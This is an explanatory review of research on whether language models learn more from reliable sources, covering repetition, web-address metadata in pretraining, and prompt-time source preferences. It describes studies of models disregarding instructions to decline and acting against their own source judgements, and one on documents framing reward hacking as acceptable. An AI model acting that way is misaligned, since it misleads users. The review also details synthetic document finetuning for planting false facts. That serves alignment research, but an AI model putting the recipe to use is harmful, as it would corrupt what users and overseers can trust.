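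Repetition also seems to have diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The measured belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 documents and 0.32 with 500.

The evidence on training order is less direct. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence and found that its activations encoded how recently it had trained on each one. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell the first dataset from the last with about 90% accuracy. Because the datasets covered different people, the experiment does not show whether a model adopts the earlier or the later claim when two conflict. Extra training on a dataset also moved its activations towards the "recent" end, so this measure partly mixes recency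 with repetition.

A model need not settle on one claim. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four language models on two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people, and compared them with versions trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, both versions became steadily more certain of an answer through the middle layers of the network. In the last few layers, the version trained on conflicting biographies became less certain as some of its probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of the network may store the two facts.

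### One statement against fifty

Suppose a reliable encyclopedia says once that velite, an invented mineral, dissolves in water, while an unreliable forum says fifty times that it does not. The rest of the corpus never mentions velite, but on other subjects it agrees with the encyclopedia and contradicts the forum.

The experiments on source records suggest that a model would favour the encyclopedia. GPT-3 repeated the better source's version in nearly every case, LLaMA-2-7B preferred the source that most other texts supported, and the model in the tag experiment also favoured the source with the better record. But none of these tests included fifty times as much text from the worse source on the disputed point.

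The results on frequency suggest that a model would lean towards the forum's claim. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would give the encyclopedia's claim a probability of 1 in 51, or about 2%. Krestnikov's models preferred a consistent false answer in 90% of comparisons when it was only four times as common as the truth. The results from Qwen3-8B are weaker evidence for the forum, since a single document had little effect and even 100 documents produced a belief rate of only 0.28. The study of fictional pairs also suggests a shift towards the forum, but a small one in some models.

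The effect Kang and Choi found could accidentally favour the encyclopedia's claim. The sentence "velite does not dissolve in water" puts "velite", "dissolve" and "water" together just as its opposite does. If someone asks what velite dissolves in, a model that relies on which words appear together might answer "water", and the forum's fifty denials would have made that answer more likely.

Li and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't clearly predict what happens when the texts that agree come from the same source, because the supporting biographies in their experiment named no source. If fifty posts from one forum count as agreement with other data, a model could learn to trust the forum more just because its posts repeat each other.

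Asked directly whether velite dissolves in water, a model would probably give the forum's answer. The encyclopedia's one statement would have to outweigh fifty others, and the preference in the tag experiment was small. This is a judgement based on experiments with different models and tasks, none of which measured how many repetitions it takes to outweigh a source's good record.

The wording of the posts would affect the margin. Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases did far more than identical copies to make a model act on a description, so fifty differently worded denials would probably do more than one post copied fifty times. The forum would lose most of its advantage if its posts disagreed with each other. If they gave fifty different years for the discovery of velite, each year would appear only once, as would the encyclopedia's, and the encyclopedia's better record could then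 decide the answer.

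## Does labelling where text came from change what pretraining stores?

Web addresses are the real-world counterpart of the define tags in the synthetic experiments. Developers usually discard the address when they prepare a corpus, which leaves only the wording of a text as evidence of its origin. Metadata conditioning keeps the address, or adds some other marker of origin, at the start of each training document. Most published tests find that this makes pretraining more efficient, but very few of them provide evidence on whether it makes a model believe accurate sources more.

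### Junk text and a marker against it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can hold. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each giving six details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The same facts appeared many times in different wording. They used how well a model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about one when each appeared 100 times.

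The researchers then diluted the useful biographies to one-eighth of the training tokens. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so each person in the pool rarely appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li put the average at 0.2 appearances when there were 200,000 useful people. Their stated proportions imply about 1.4, but either figure is far below the 100 appearances of each useful person.

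The table compares each condition with training on 100 appearances of each useful fact and no junk.

| Junk text | Marker on useful text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to no junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeated people | No | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 600 | about 2/3 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
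| The same 1,000 people, over and over | No | 100 | unchanged |
| Rarely repeated people | Yes | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Rarely repeated people | Yes | 300 | unchanged |

The marker was a single special token in front of every useful biography, and nothing in the data explained what it meant. When each fact appeared 100 times, a model stored about ten times as much knowledge with the token as without it. Without the token, a model needed somewhere between 300 and 600 appearances of each fact to do as well. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the damage from junk, because the researchers searched more widely for good training settings in the conditions that went badly than in those that went well.

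Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them without being told which ones they are. They also report that marking the junk text works, which suggests that the model only needs a way to tell the two kinds of text apart. Both kinds use the same sentence templates and pool of names, so an unmarked biography gives little early sign of whether its facts will appear again. A marker at the front gives the model that sign before it reaches the first fact.

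### Useful because repeated

Allen-Zhu and Li liken their marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, which they describe as marking "high-credibility data". But nothing in the junk data was false. The same procedure generated both the useful and the junk biographies, and no text in the corpus contradicted either. The only difference was that the facts in the useful biographies recurred. By this standard, a website that told one invented story in a hundred versions would be more useful than a careful archive that stated each fact once.

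In the tag experiment, by contrast, the two sources supplied the same number of definitions but differed in whether those definitions agreed with other text.

The junk experiment also has no equivalent of the tag experiment's second stage. Every marked fact appeared at least 100 times, so storing it lowered the loss directly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the marker would help the model store a fact when doing so wouldn't otherwise lower the loss. A test could put the marker on a new person who appears only once or twice, then compare how well the model remembers that person and an equally rare person without the marker.

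### Web addresses at realistic scale

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They counted the loss only on the document, so the model saw the domain name but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left the domain names out. The cooldown matters because users don't put a domain name in front of their questions. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmark tasks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the documents alone.

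In the main test, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text matched a standard model trained on 240 billion, using a third fewer tokens.

| Task | Standard, 160 billion tokens | Standard, 240 billion tokens | With addresses, 160 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 35.2 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
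| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 46.0 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 36.1 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 64.1 | 63.8 |

The averages are equal, but the individual results are uneven. Adding addresses raised MMLU by 0.2 points, while training on 50% more text raised it by 1.0. If addresses simply made the model store more facts, MMLU should have risen more, since it covers the widest range of academic knowledge. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, and they sampled 1,000 questions per task, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. They argue that variation between runs should be low. The average also improved at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three different corpora, so it is better evidence than any one row of the table.

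TruthfulQA comes closest to testing whether a model has absorbed popular falsehoods. The gain of 3.3 points might mean that addresses helped the model discount careless sites, but the score can also rise without any sensitivity to sources. The standard model gained 2.6 points from extra text alone, and the same amount from better-selected documents. *KoCo* (2026) replaces the address with a richer description of a document's source and role, and reports better results than address-based methods at 1.6 billion parameters. It also makes a stronger claim about TruthfulQA, crediting a significant gain to conditioning on reliable sources. That is an interpretation, because the score does not measure whether the model learned less from unreliable documents.

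Developers have begun to use the technique in production. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large openly released model, describes starting each training example with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The report says this is done for efficiency, because the line makes the text that follows easier to predict.

### Addresses without meaning

The model could have learned the reputation of a site like en.wikipedia.org from other text about it. To rule out this explanation, Gao and colleagues converted each address into a random string, so that every document from one site began with the same meaningless code. The average stayed at 56.7, so the benefit does not depend on what a site's name means. The codes work like the define tags.

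The benefit does not seem to depend on sources either. In another version, a language model wrote a two- or three-word topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and these topics replaced the addresses. The average was 56.6. Topics helped about as much as addresses, even though grouping documents by subject mixes good and bad sites together.

Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why grouping helps. The model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources or topics, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. Or it may organize its internal representations of a varied corpus better without learning anything about the quality of each group. Only the first hypothesis involves anything like trust. The result with topics fits both, because some topics could be more useful than others. The researchers say they have no mechanistic understanding of the effect.

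In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model given full web addresses matched the standard model's performance after only 60 billion tokens. Quality scores from 0 to 5 brought no benefit, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. The scores ought to have helped if models mainly need to know which documents deserve attention. However, a classifier assigned them according to how educational each text was, so the test reveals little about the effect of labelling accuracy. The team also could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' schedule, which has a cooldown at the end, and suggests that differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain why. Addresses helped when the team mixed unlabelled documents in throughout training.

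A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), partly reversed the finding on quality. Training with the same scores in steps at least ten times finer gave an average of 47.3, compared with 46.7 for standard training and 47.7 for full addresses. The coarse scores again had no effect. They took only three values because the corpus excluded everything that scored below 3.

The same study also tried five new tokens that were identical for every document and so carried no information about it. The average was 47.1, so part of the benefit can come from markers that don't label anything. The model learned to use these tokens differently for documents of different quality, so it was apparently picking up quality from the text itself. Small classifiers that read the models' activations also predicted document quality better for models trained with addresses than for the standard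 model. This is some evidence that addresses help a model represent quality, though quality here again means educational value.

### When the question is short

Most of the benefits above come from tests that put five worked examples before the question. Without the examples, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's address-trained model scored almost the same as the standard one (46.9 and 46.7).

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, reproduced the pattern in a fully controlled setting. They generated strings of symbols from 32 related artificial grammars and put a label naming the exact grammar in front of half the training strings. At test time, the models had to continue unlabelled strings correctly. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time and one trained with labels never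 did. Given the first 25, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, respectively.

The researchers traced the failure to the models' activations. After a short prompt, the unlabelled model's activations contained information about which grammar was in use, but those of the label-trained models contained almost none. Training with labels seems to make a model less likely to infer the kind of text from its opening words. If the same happens with real web addresses, it would matter for source trust, because a typical user's question is short and includes no address. But ordinary language offers more clues than these strings did, and the label-trained models of Gao and colleagues did not fail in this way after their cooldown.

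### Addresses in the prompt

Gao and colleagues also put web addresses in front of questions after training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without an address, 53.6 with boards.4chan.org and 60.9 with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. The researchers then made up an address for each task, such as www.factquizmaster.com for the science questions. The model's average over ten tasks, with worked examples in the prompt, rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same addresses barely changed the standard model's average. Putting en.wikipedia.org in front of freely generated text also reduced its toxicity severalfold compared with ordinary generation from the standard model.

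The model had the same parameters in all three conditions, so it had stored whatever it needed for the better answers even when it gave the worse ones. The 4chan result isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, because the address changed what kind of text the model was predicting. A trivia site is also full of questions followed by short correct answers, so its address may have made up for the missing examples. That would explain why the gain was 6.2 points here and only half a point in the tests that included examples.

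Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested more directly whether a model can use provenance to choose between competing answers. They trained models on world news, with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. Such a corpus contains facts that differ by country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. The researchers asked questions about such facts, named the country in the prompt, and counted how often a model's preference moved in the right direction for both countries. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels did this in 24.1% of pairs and the model trained without them in 21.4%. At 1 billion, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. In a separate test of how well models predicted unseen articles, the web address alone gave most of the benefit.

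Labels in training therefore added a little to what the prompt already did, and both models failed on most pairs. Since the American and Australian answers are both correct, choosing between them involves no judgement of reliability. The experiment suggests that a model can link a fact to its origin and use that fact when the origin is relevant. If that also held for falsehoods, an address could make a false claim less likely to appear in ordinary answers, because the model would have learned it as something a particular site contains. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's result implies that a marker also helps a model store whatever its source repeats, true or false. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by pretraining a model with addresses on a corpus where two sites repeat their claims equally often, but one contradicts the rest of the corpus. They could then ask the model about both sites'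 claims with no address in the prompt.

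## Are models persuaded by documents that merely look credible?

A document's text, like its web address, often suggests how far to trust it. It may quote a professor at a famous university, name the agency behind a report, or use a specialist's technical terms. If models learn more from text that looks reliable, they should absorb a false claim better when it comes with such signals. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with generated articles, textbooks and papers, which are much closer to ordinary text than the random strings of the tag experiment. Models absorbed the false claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous names, invented names or nobody. This is the main evidence against a strong effect of apparent credibility, although the experiment could have missed a weak one.

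### Planting a false fact

Synthetic document finetuning trains a finished model further on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Slocum and colleagues used it mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an instruction-following Meta model with 70 billion parameters. One of the false claims they used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

The process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at Fibonacci ratios, the context includes a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-imaging study, all invented. A language model then lists types of document, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them once. This produces 40,000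 documents of about 500 tokens each, for about $80 per fact.

The researchers train the model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. They also start every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they leave out of the loss so that the model sees the tag but does not learn to predict it. Without these two steps, models tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text also reduces the bias towards the planted topic in a model's activations.

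Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in language models, usually one per model. The facts fell into four groups. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Group | Example | Conflict with what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but no basic knowledge |
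| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

### Three tests of belief depth

Belief depth is how much a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues measured it in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that do not mention it. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough estimates of quantities only indirectly related to the claim, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the claim or the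 true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. In one test, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that stated the fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation. The researchers also had Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, think for up to 1,200 tokens, and the extra reasoning barely reduced its belief in the fact.

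The third measure tests how the model represents the planted claim internally, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and labels a statement as true or false. If a probe trained on ordinary facts labels the planted claim true and the real fact false, the model represents the planted claim much as it represents its other knowledge. In a stricter version, the probes were also trained on other planted facts, both true and false, to find any pattern that would distinguish the false ones.

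Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three measures except with the egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. The stricter probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. Detection does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved a fact, because the generated documents used words like "surprising" more often than web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

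The prompting results show why one measure is not enough. A model given the false fact in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) also applied it to indirectly related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post about earlier work on the same method, likewise argues that putting a false fact in the system prompt does not make a model believe it in the sense that matters.

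Even a large set of documents can have limited effects on a model's behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, in which learning one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more widely.

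### Famous names, invented names and no names

For the credibility test, Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. They then compared models trained on each version with models trained on the originals.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the fictional ones | No difference |
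| Believable invented people and institutions fill the same places | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility, real or invented | No difference |
| Lay terms replace technical language | Lower on some measures |

Slocum and colleagues report no "strong effects" from the apparent credibility of the people and institutions, and conclude that credibility mattered less than how consistently and directly the documents supported the claim. The paper shows the results in a bar chart without printed scores, so the exact size of any small difference is unknown.

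The lower scores for lay language are the only sign that an authoritative style may help, but they have other possible causes. Rewriting the documents in lay language changed much more of the text than swapping names did, and often made them more generic. The researchers say the drop was largest on Context Comparison, a test in which the model reads detailed accounts of the true and false versions, then reasons about which is more likely. Those accounts are highly technical, so a model trained on lay documents may have done worse because the vocabulary was less familiar, regardless of how authoritative the documents seemed. The chart shows results for open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and the prompt telling the model to doubt its training, but not for Context Comparison.

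In a related test, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with the context, or more direct in supporting the claim, substantially increased belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Llama 3.3 70B rated the finished documents on most subjects as looking highly machine-generated, yet training on them still changed its answers.

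### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether explicit warnings would make models less likely to believe false documents. They put a sentence at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary that pointed out which parts were false. A third version called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All of these warnings reduced belief in the egregiously false claims, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

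When the researchers asked the models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warning and recognized that the documents were false. Either the models did not use this ability during training, or they used it and stored the claims anyway.

An instruction to pretend did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered as if it had never learned the facts. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, where it stopped the model from adopting the egregious facts but only weakened belief in the others on some tests.

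An informal experiment in *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, came closer to varying the source. One version attributed false training text to a known fiction author, and another had a credible expert deny the claim. Both seemed to reduce belief significantly, while a plain statement that the document was false did little. A commenter pointed out that the experiment tested only one claim, so the model might have learned to disbelieve just that claim. The poster agreed, said the result was largely due to this and to differences in phrasing, and reported difficulty getting general denials to work.

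In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, and varied who was speaking. Each reaction was written from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. They then measured how far the models had shifted towards that belief on kinds of question not used in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in a thought record and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. Across the three models, the shift from the worksheet was between 51% and 61% of the shift from the model's own replies.

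The models learned to predict the text about equally well in all four formats, so the differences in the shift must come from something the loss does not capture. This supports the idea that a text's framing affects how much a model internalizes from it. It is weaker evidence about credibility, because Sam is no more or less reliable than a worksheet, and the beliefs were about the self rather than facts that other text could confirm.

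### What did make a difference

Models applied the false fact more widely when the training documents were more diverse. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the fact in practical tasks, questions about its consequences and rough estimates.

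Diversity may also explain why documents worked better than plain explanatory text stating the same false claim, even with equal amounts of training text.

The number of documents also mattered. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models strongly favoured the more plausible false facts on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. More documents continued to increase belief in egregious false facts and belief as measured by Context Comparison.

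Repeating a smaller set of documents could replace some of this text. For the same number of training steps, training on 2,000 documents repeated many times instilled the more plausible facts about as well as training on 40,000 different documents. But belief in one egregious fact, about the meaning of an "ignore below" comment in code, fell from 80% to 50% on the open-ended questions.

A false claim's plausibility to the model before finetuning was a good predictor of whether the model believed it afterward. The researchers measured plausibility by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording the average log-probability it assigned to the false answers. Across the 24 facts, they report that this figure predicted belief after finetuning with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, meaning it accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts. When they asked the same model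 to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, the ratings were a relatively weak predictor.

Part of this relationship follows from the measures themselves, which count how often the finetuned model's answers match the false version, not how much training changed them. The original model already favoured many of the false claims set after the knowledge cutoff, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The false version was that these events had not happened, so it would have scored well after very little training.

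### Why the result differs from the tag experiment

A source's record did affect learning in the tag experiment, but that experiment differs from the credibility test in at least five ways that could explain the conflicting results.

Slocum and colleagues did not supply a record of past accuracy, so any reputation a famous institution had with the model came from pretraining. A name inside a document is a weak clue to who wrote it, because careless websites quote professors too. A model may therefore never have had reason to learn more from pages that mention Oxford. A web address or a newspaper's masthead is tied much more closely to a single source. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that citing authorities does not create trust, but leaves open whether a good record does.

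Repetition probably mattered a great deal. Stage two of the tag experiment took only about 40 parameter updates and did not reward storing a new definition. Slocum and colleagues trained for about 5,000 updates on documents that all assumed the same claim. After the first few hundred documents on cakes, a model that had stored "450°F" could predict the rest better, whoever they quoted. Training therefore strongly favored learning the claim from every version of the documents. This explanation also fits the finding that consistency and directness mattered more than realism.

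Scores may have been so close to their maximum, with nearly every answer matching the false version, that more credible documents could hardly raise them. When comparing models of different sizes, Slocum and colleagues described the open-ended questions as "already near saturation" at 40,000 documents. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the egregious facts left more room for improvement. Scores near the maximum can also fall, as some did with lay language, yet removing every mark of credibility did not lower them.

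There is less evidence that the model discounted the invented people and institutions. If it had, famous names should have raised the scores, and removing all the names might have done so too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also found that finetuning Qwen3-8B on documents about one false fact weakened its ability to tell real people, places and organizations from invented ones, so any discount might have shrunk during training. However, famous names could have had two effects that cancelled out, since a model may know enough about a well-known cookery school to find it unlikely that the school recommends 450°F.

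The fifth difference is that each of Slocum and colleagues' models saw only one version of the documents. The tag experiment trained a single model on both a reliable and an unreliable source, so there was a difference in reliability for it to learn. Documents in the credibility test all began with the same tag, and within each version their sources looked about equally credible. The effect in the tag experiment was also small, and a comparison across at most 24 facts could easily miss an effect of that size.

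The two results are therefore compatible. Repetition seems the most likely reason for the missing effect, since this explanation follows from how training works and fits the paper's other findings, but no experiment has varied repetition and credibility together.

A study that did this could train a model in two stages. In the first, the model would read articles on many subjects from two invented newspapers, while the rest of the data supported one paper and contradicted the other. In the second, it would read new claims, each appearing in only one of the papers and repeated in one to 10,000 differently worded articles. Other models would skip the first stage and read versions of the second-stage articles that contained famous or invented names. The researchers would record both the probability each model gave to a claim and the share of its answers that agreed with the claim, because the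 probability can keep rising after nearly every answer agrees.

| Possible reason for the missing effect | What the experiment would find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| No record of past accuracy | The paper with the better record has more influence, but famous names have no advantage over invented ones |
| Repetition of one claim | The better paper's advantage appears with a few articles per claim and disappears with thousands, even in the probabilities |
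| Discounting of invented names | Famous names have an advantage when there are few articles, even without the first stage |
| Scores near their maximum | With thousands of articles, the shares of matching answers are equal but the probabilities still differ |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once. The comparison with few articles per claim would be the most informative, because the model is less likely to store a claim regardless of its source. It would also be cheap, since Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 on 40,000 documents.

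## Which sources do trained models favour when they read them in a prompt?

When a chatbot searches the web, or a user pastes in an article, the model reads text from a named source in its prompt. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models tend to prefer famous outlets and people whom the prompt calls experts, but respond only weakly to how accurate a source is. These preferences come from earlier training, but they are only indirect evidence of which sources the model trusted in its training data, because a model can learn to prefer a source without internalizing more of its text.

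### Where a preference could come from

A preference for a source may come from what other people have written about its reputation, not from the source's own text.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant, could also make a model prefer certain sources. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example conversations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters like answers that cite famous outlets, the model may learn to favour those outlets, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

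The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model might have learned far more from an encyclopedia than from a forum, yet repeat a forum post because post-training rewarded it for using the documents in its prompt. Likewise, a chatbot's citation of a propaganda site after a web search does not show that the site's articles influenced its parameters.

### One story under two names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about equally often. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 Mini showed strong preferences for particular outlets, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models showed weak ones.

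The models' preferences depended on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. The preferences also depended on how the source was named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but in 53% when identified by its X handle.

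The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still chose articles labelled with those outlets' names when the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

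Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly, and Khan and colleagues think this may be because the models' training data share web text. They tested a simple version of this idea by counting how often each outlet's name occurs with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. However, the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from text about them.

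### Popular sites and reliable sites

Khan and colleagues did not measure whether the preferred sources were more accurate. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses with independent reliability scores for 132 news sites. They chose the sites so that popular and obscure ones were equally likely to be reliable.

In one experiment, 13 models each estimated a number, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. Each model then read that a website gave a particular figure, which was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and answered again. A model that took reliability into account would move its answer further towards the site's figure when the site was reliable.

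The models barely favoured more reliable or more popular sites. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between how much a model's answer changed and the site's reliability was 0.03. For the site's popularity it was 0.07. When two sites made the same claim, every model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing between sites.

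Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. Their design may understate what models can do, because a news site's general record is weak evidence of how accurately it reports school statistics. The wording of the claim seems a less likely cause, since two models gave similar results when the prompt said a web search had confirmed what the site reported.

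### Misjudging a source and failing to act on a judgement

A model that follows a bad source may have misjudged it, or may have recognized the source as bad and used its claim anyway.

Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these failures by having models rate each site before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the independent scores, so the models' judgement was moderately accurate. The size of the change in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the independent scores. The models thus only partly used their judgements, so even perfect judgement would not have fixed the problem. The 0.46 may be too high, because the models apparently rated the sites after seeing the claim, and an implausible claim could have lowered both the rating and the change.

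Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a clearer gap between judgement and action in *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy). They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, each with a matching web address. In every test, they instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows the percentage of wrong responses when the bad source was a 4chan-style text.

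| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 4chan text has the answer, so the model should decline | 90.5 | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| The 4chan text contradicts a *Britannica* text | 18.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The model writes a summary from both texts | 45.7 | 19.7 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always followed *Britannica* when it disagreed with the 4chan post, so the model could tell the two sources apart. Yet it repeated the 4chan figure almost every time when no better source was available. The prompt had told it to answer "I don't know" in that situation, so it was not following instructions, even if a dubious post is arguably still some evidence and a user would arguably rather have an uncertain answer than none.

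All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described fan fiction as "not a factual source" in its reasoning, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. With real news articles, it often declined to choose between Reuters and an unreliable site, even while explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy. Models that reason before answering did better overall, perhaps because they could use a judgement they had already written down.

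*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested models with invented sources so that real reputations would not affect the results. Models preferred some types of source to others, but repeating a less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference.

### When the prompt gives the source's accuracy

Researchers can also state a source's accuracy in the prompt, so that the model does not need to know its reputation. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, had four models answer 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They then repeated each question, adding that a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to that option.

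| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

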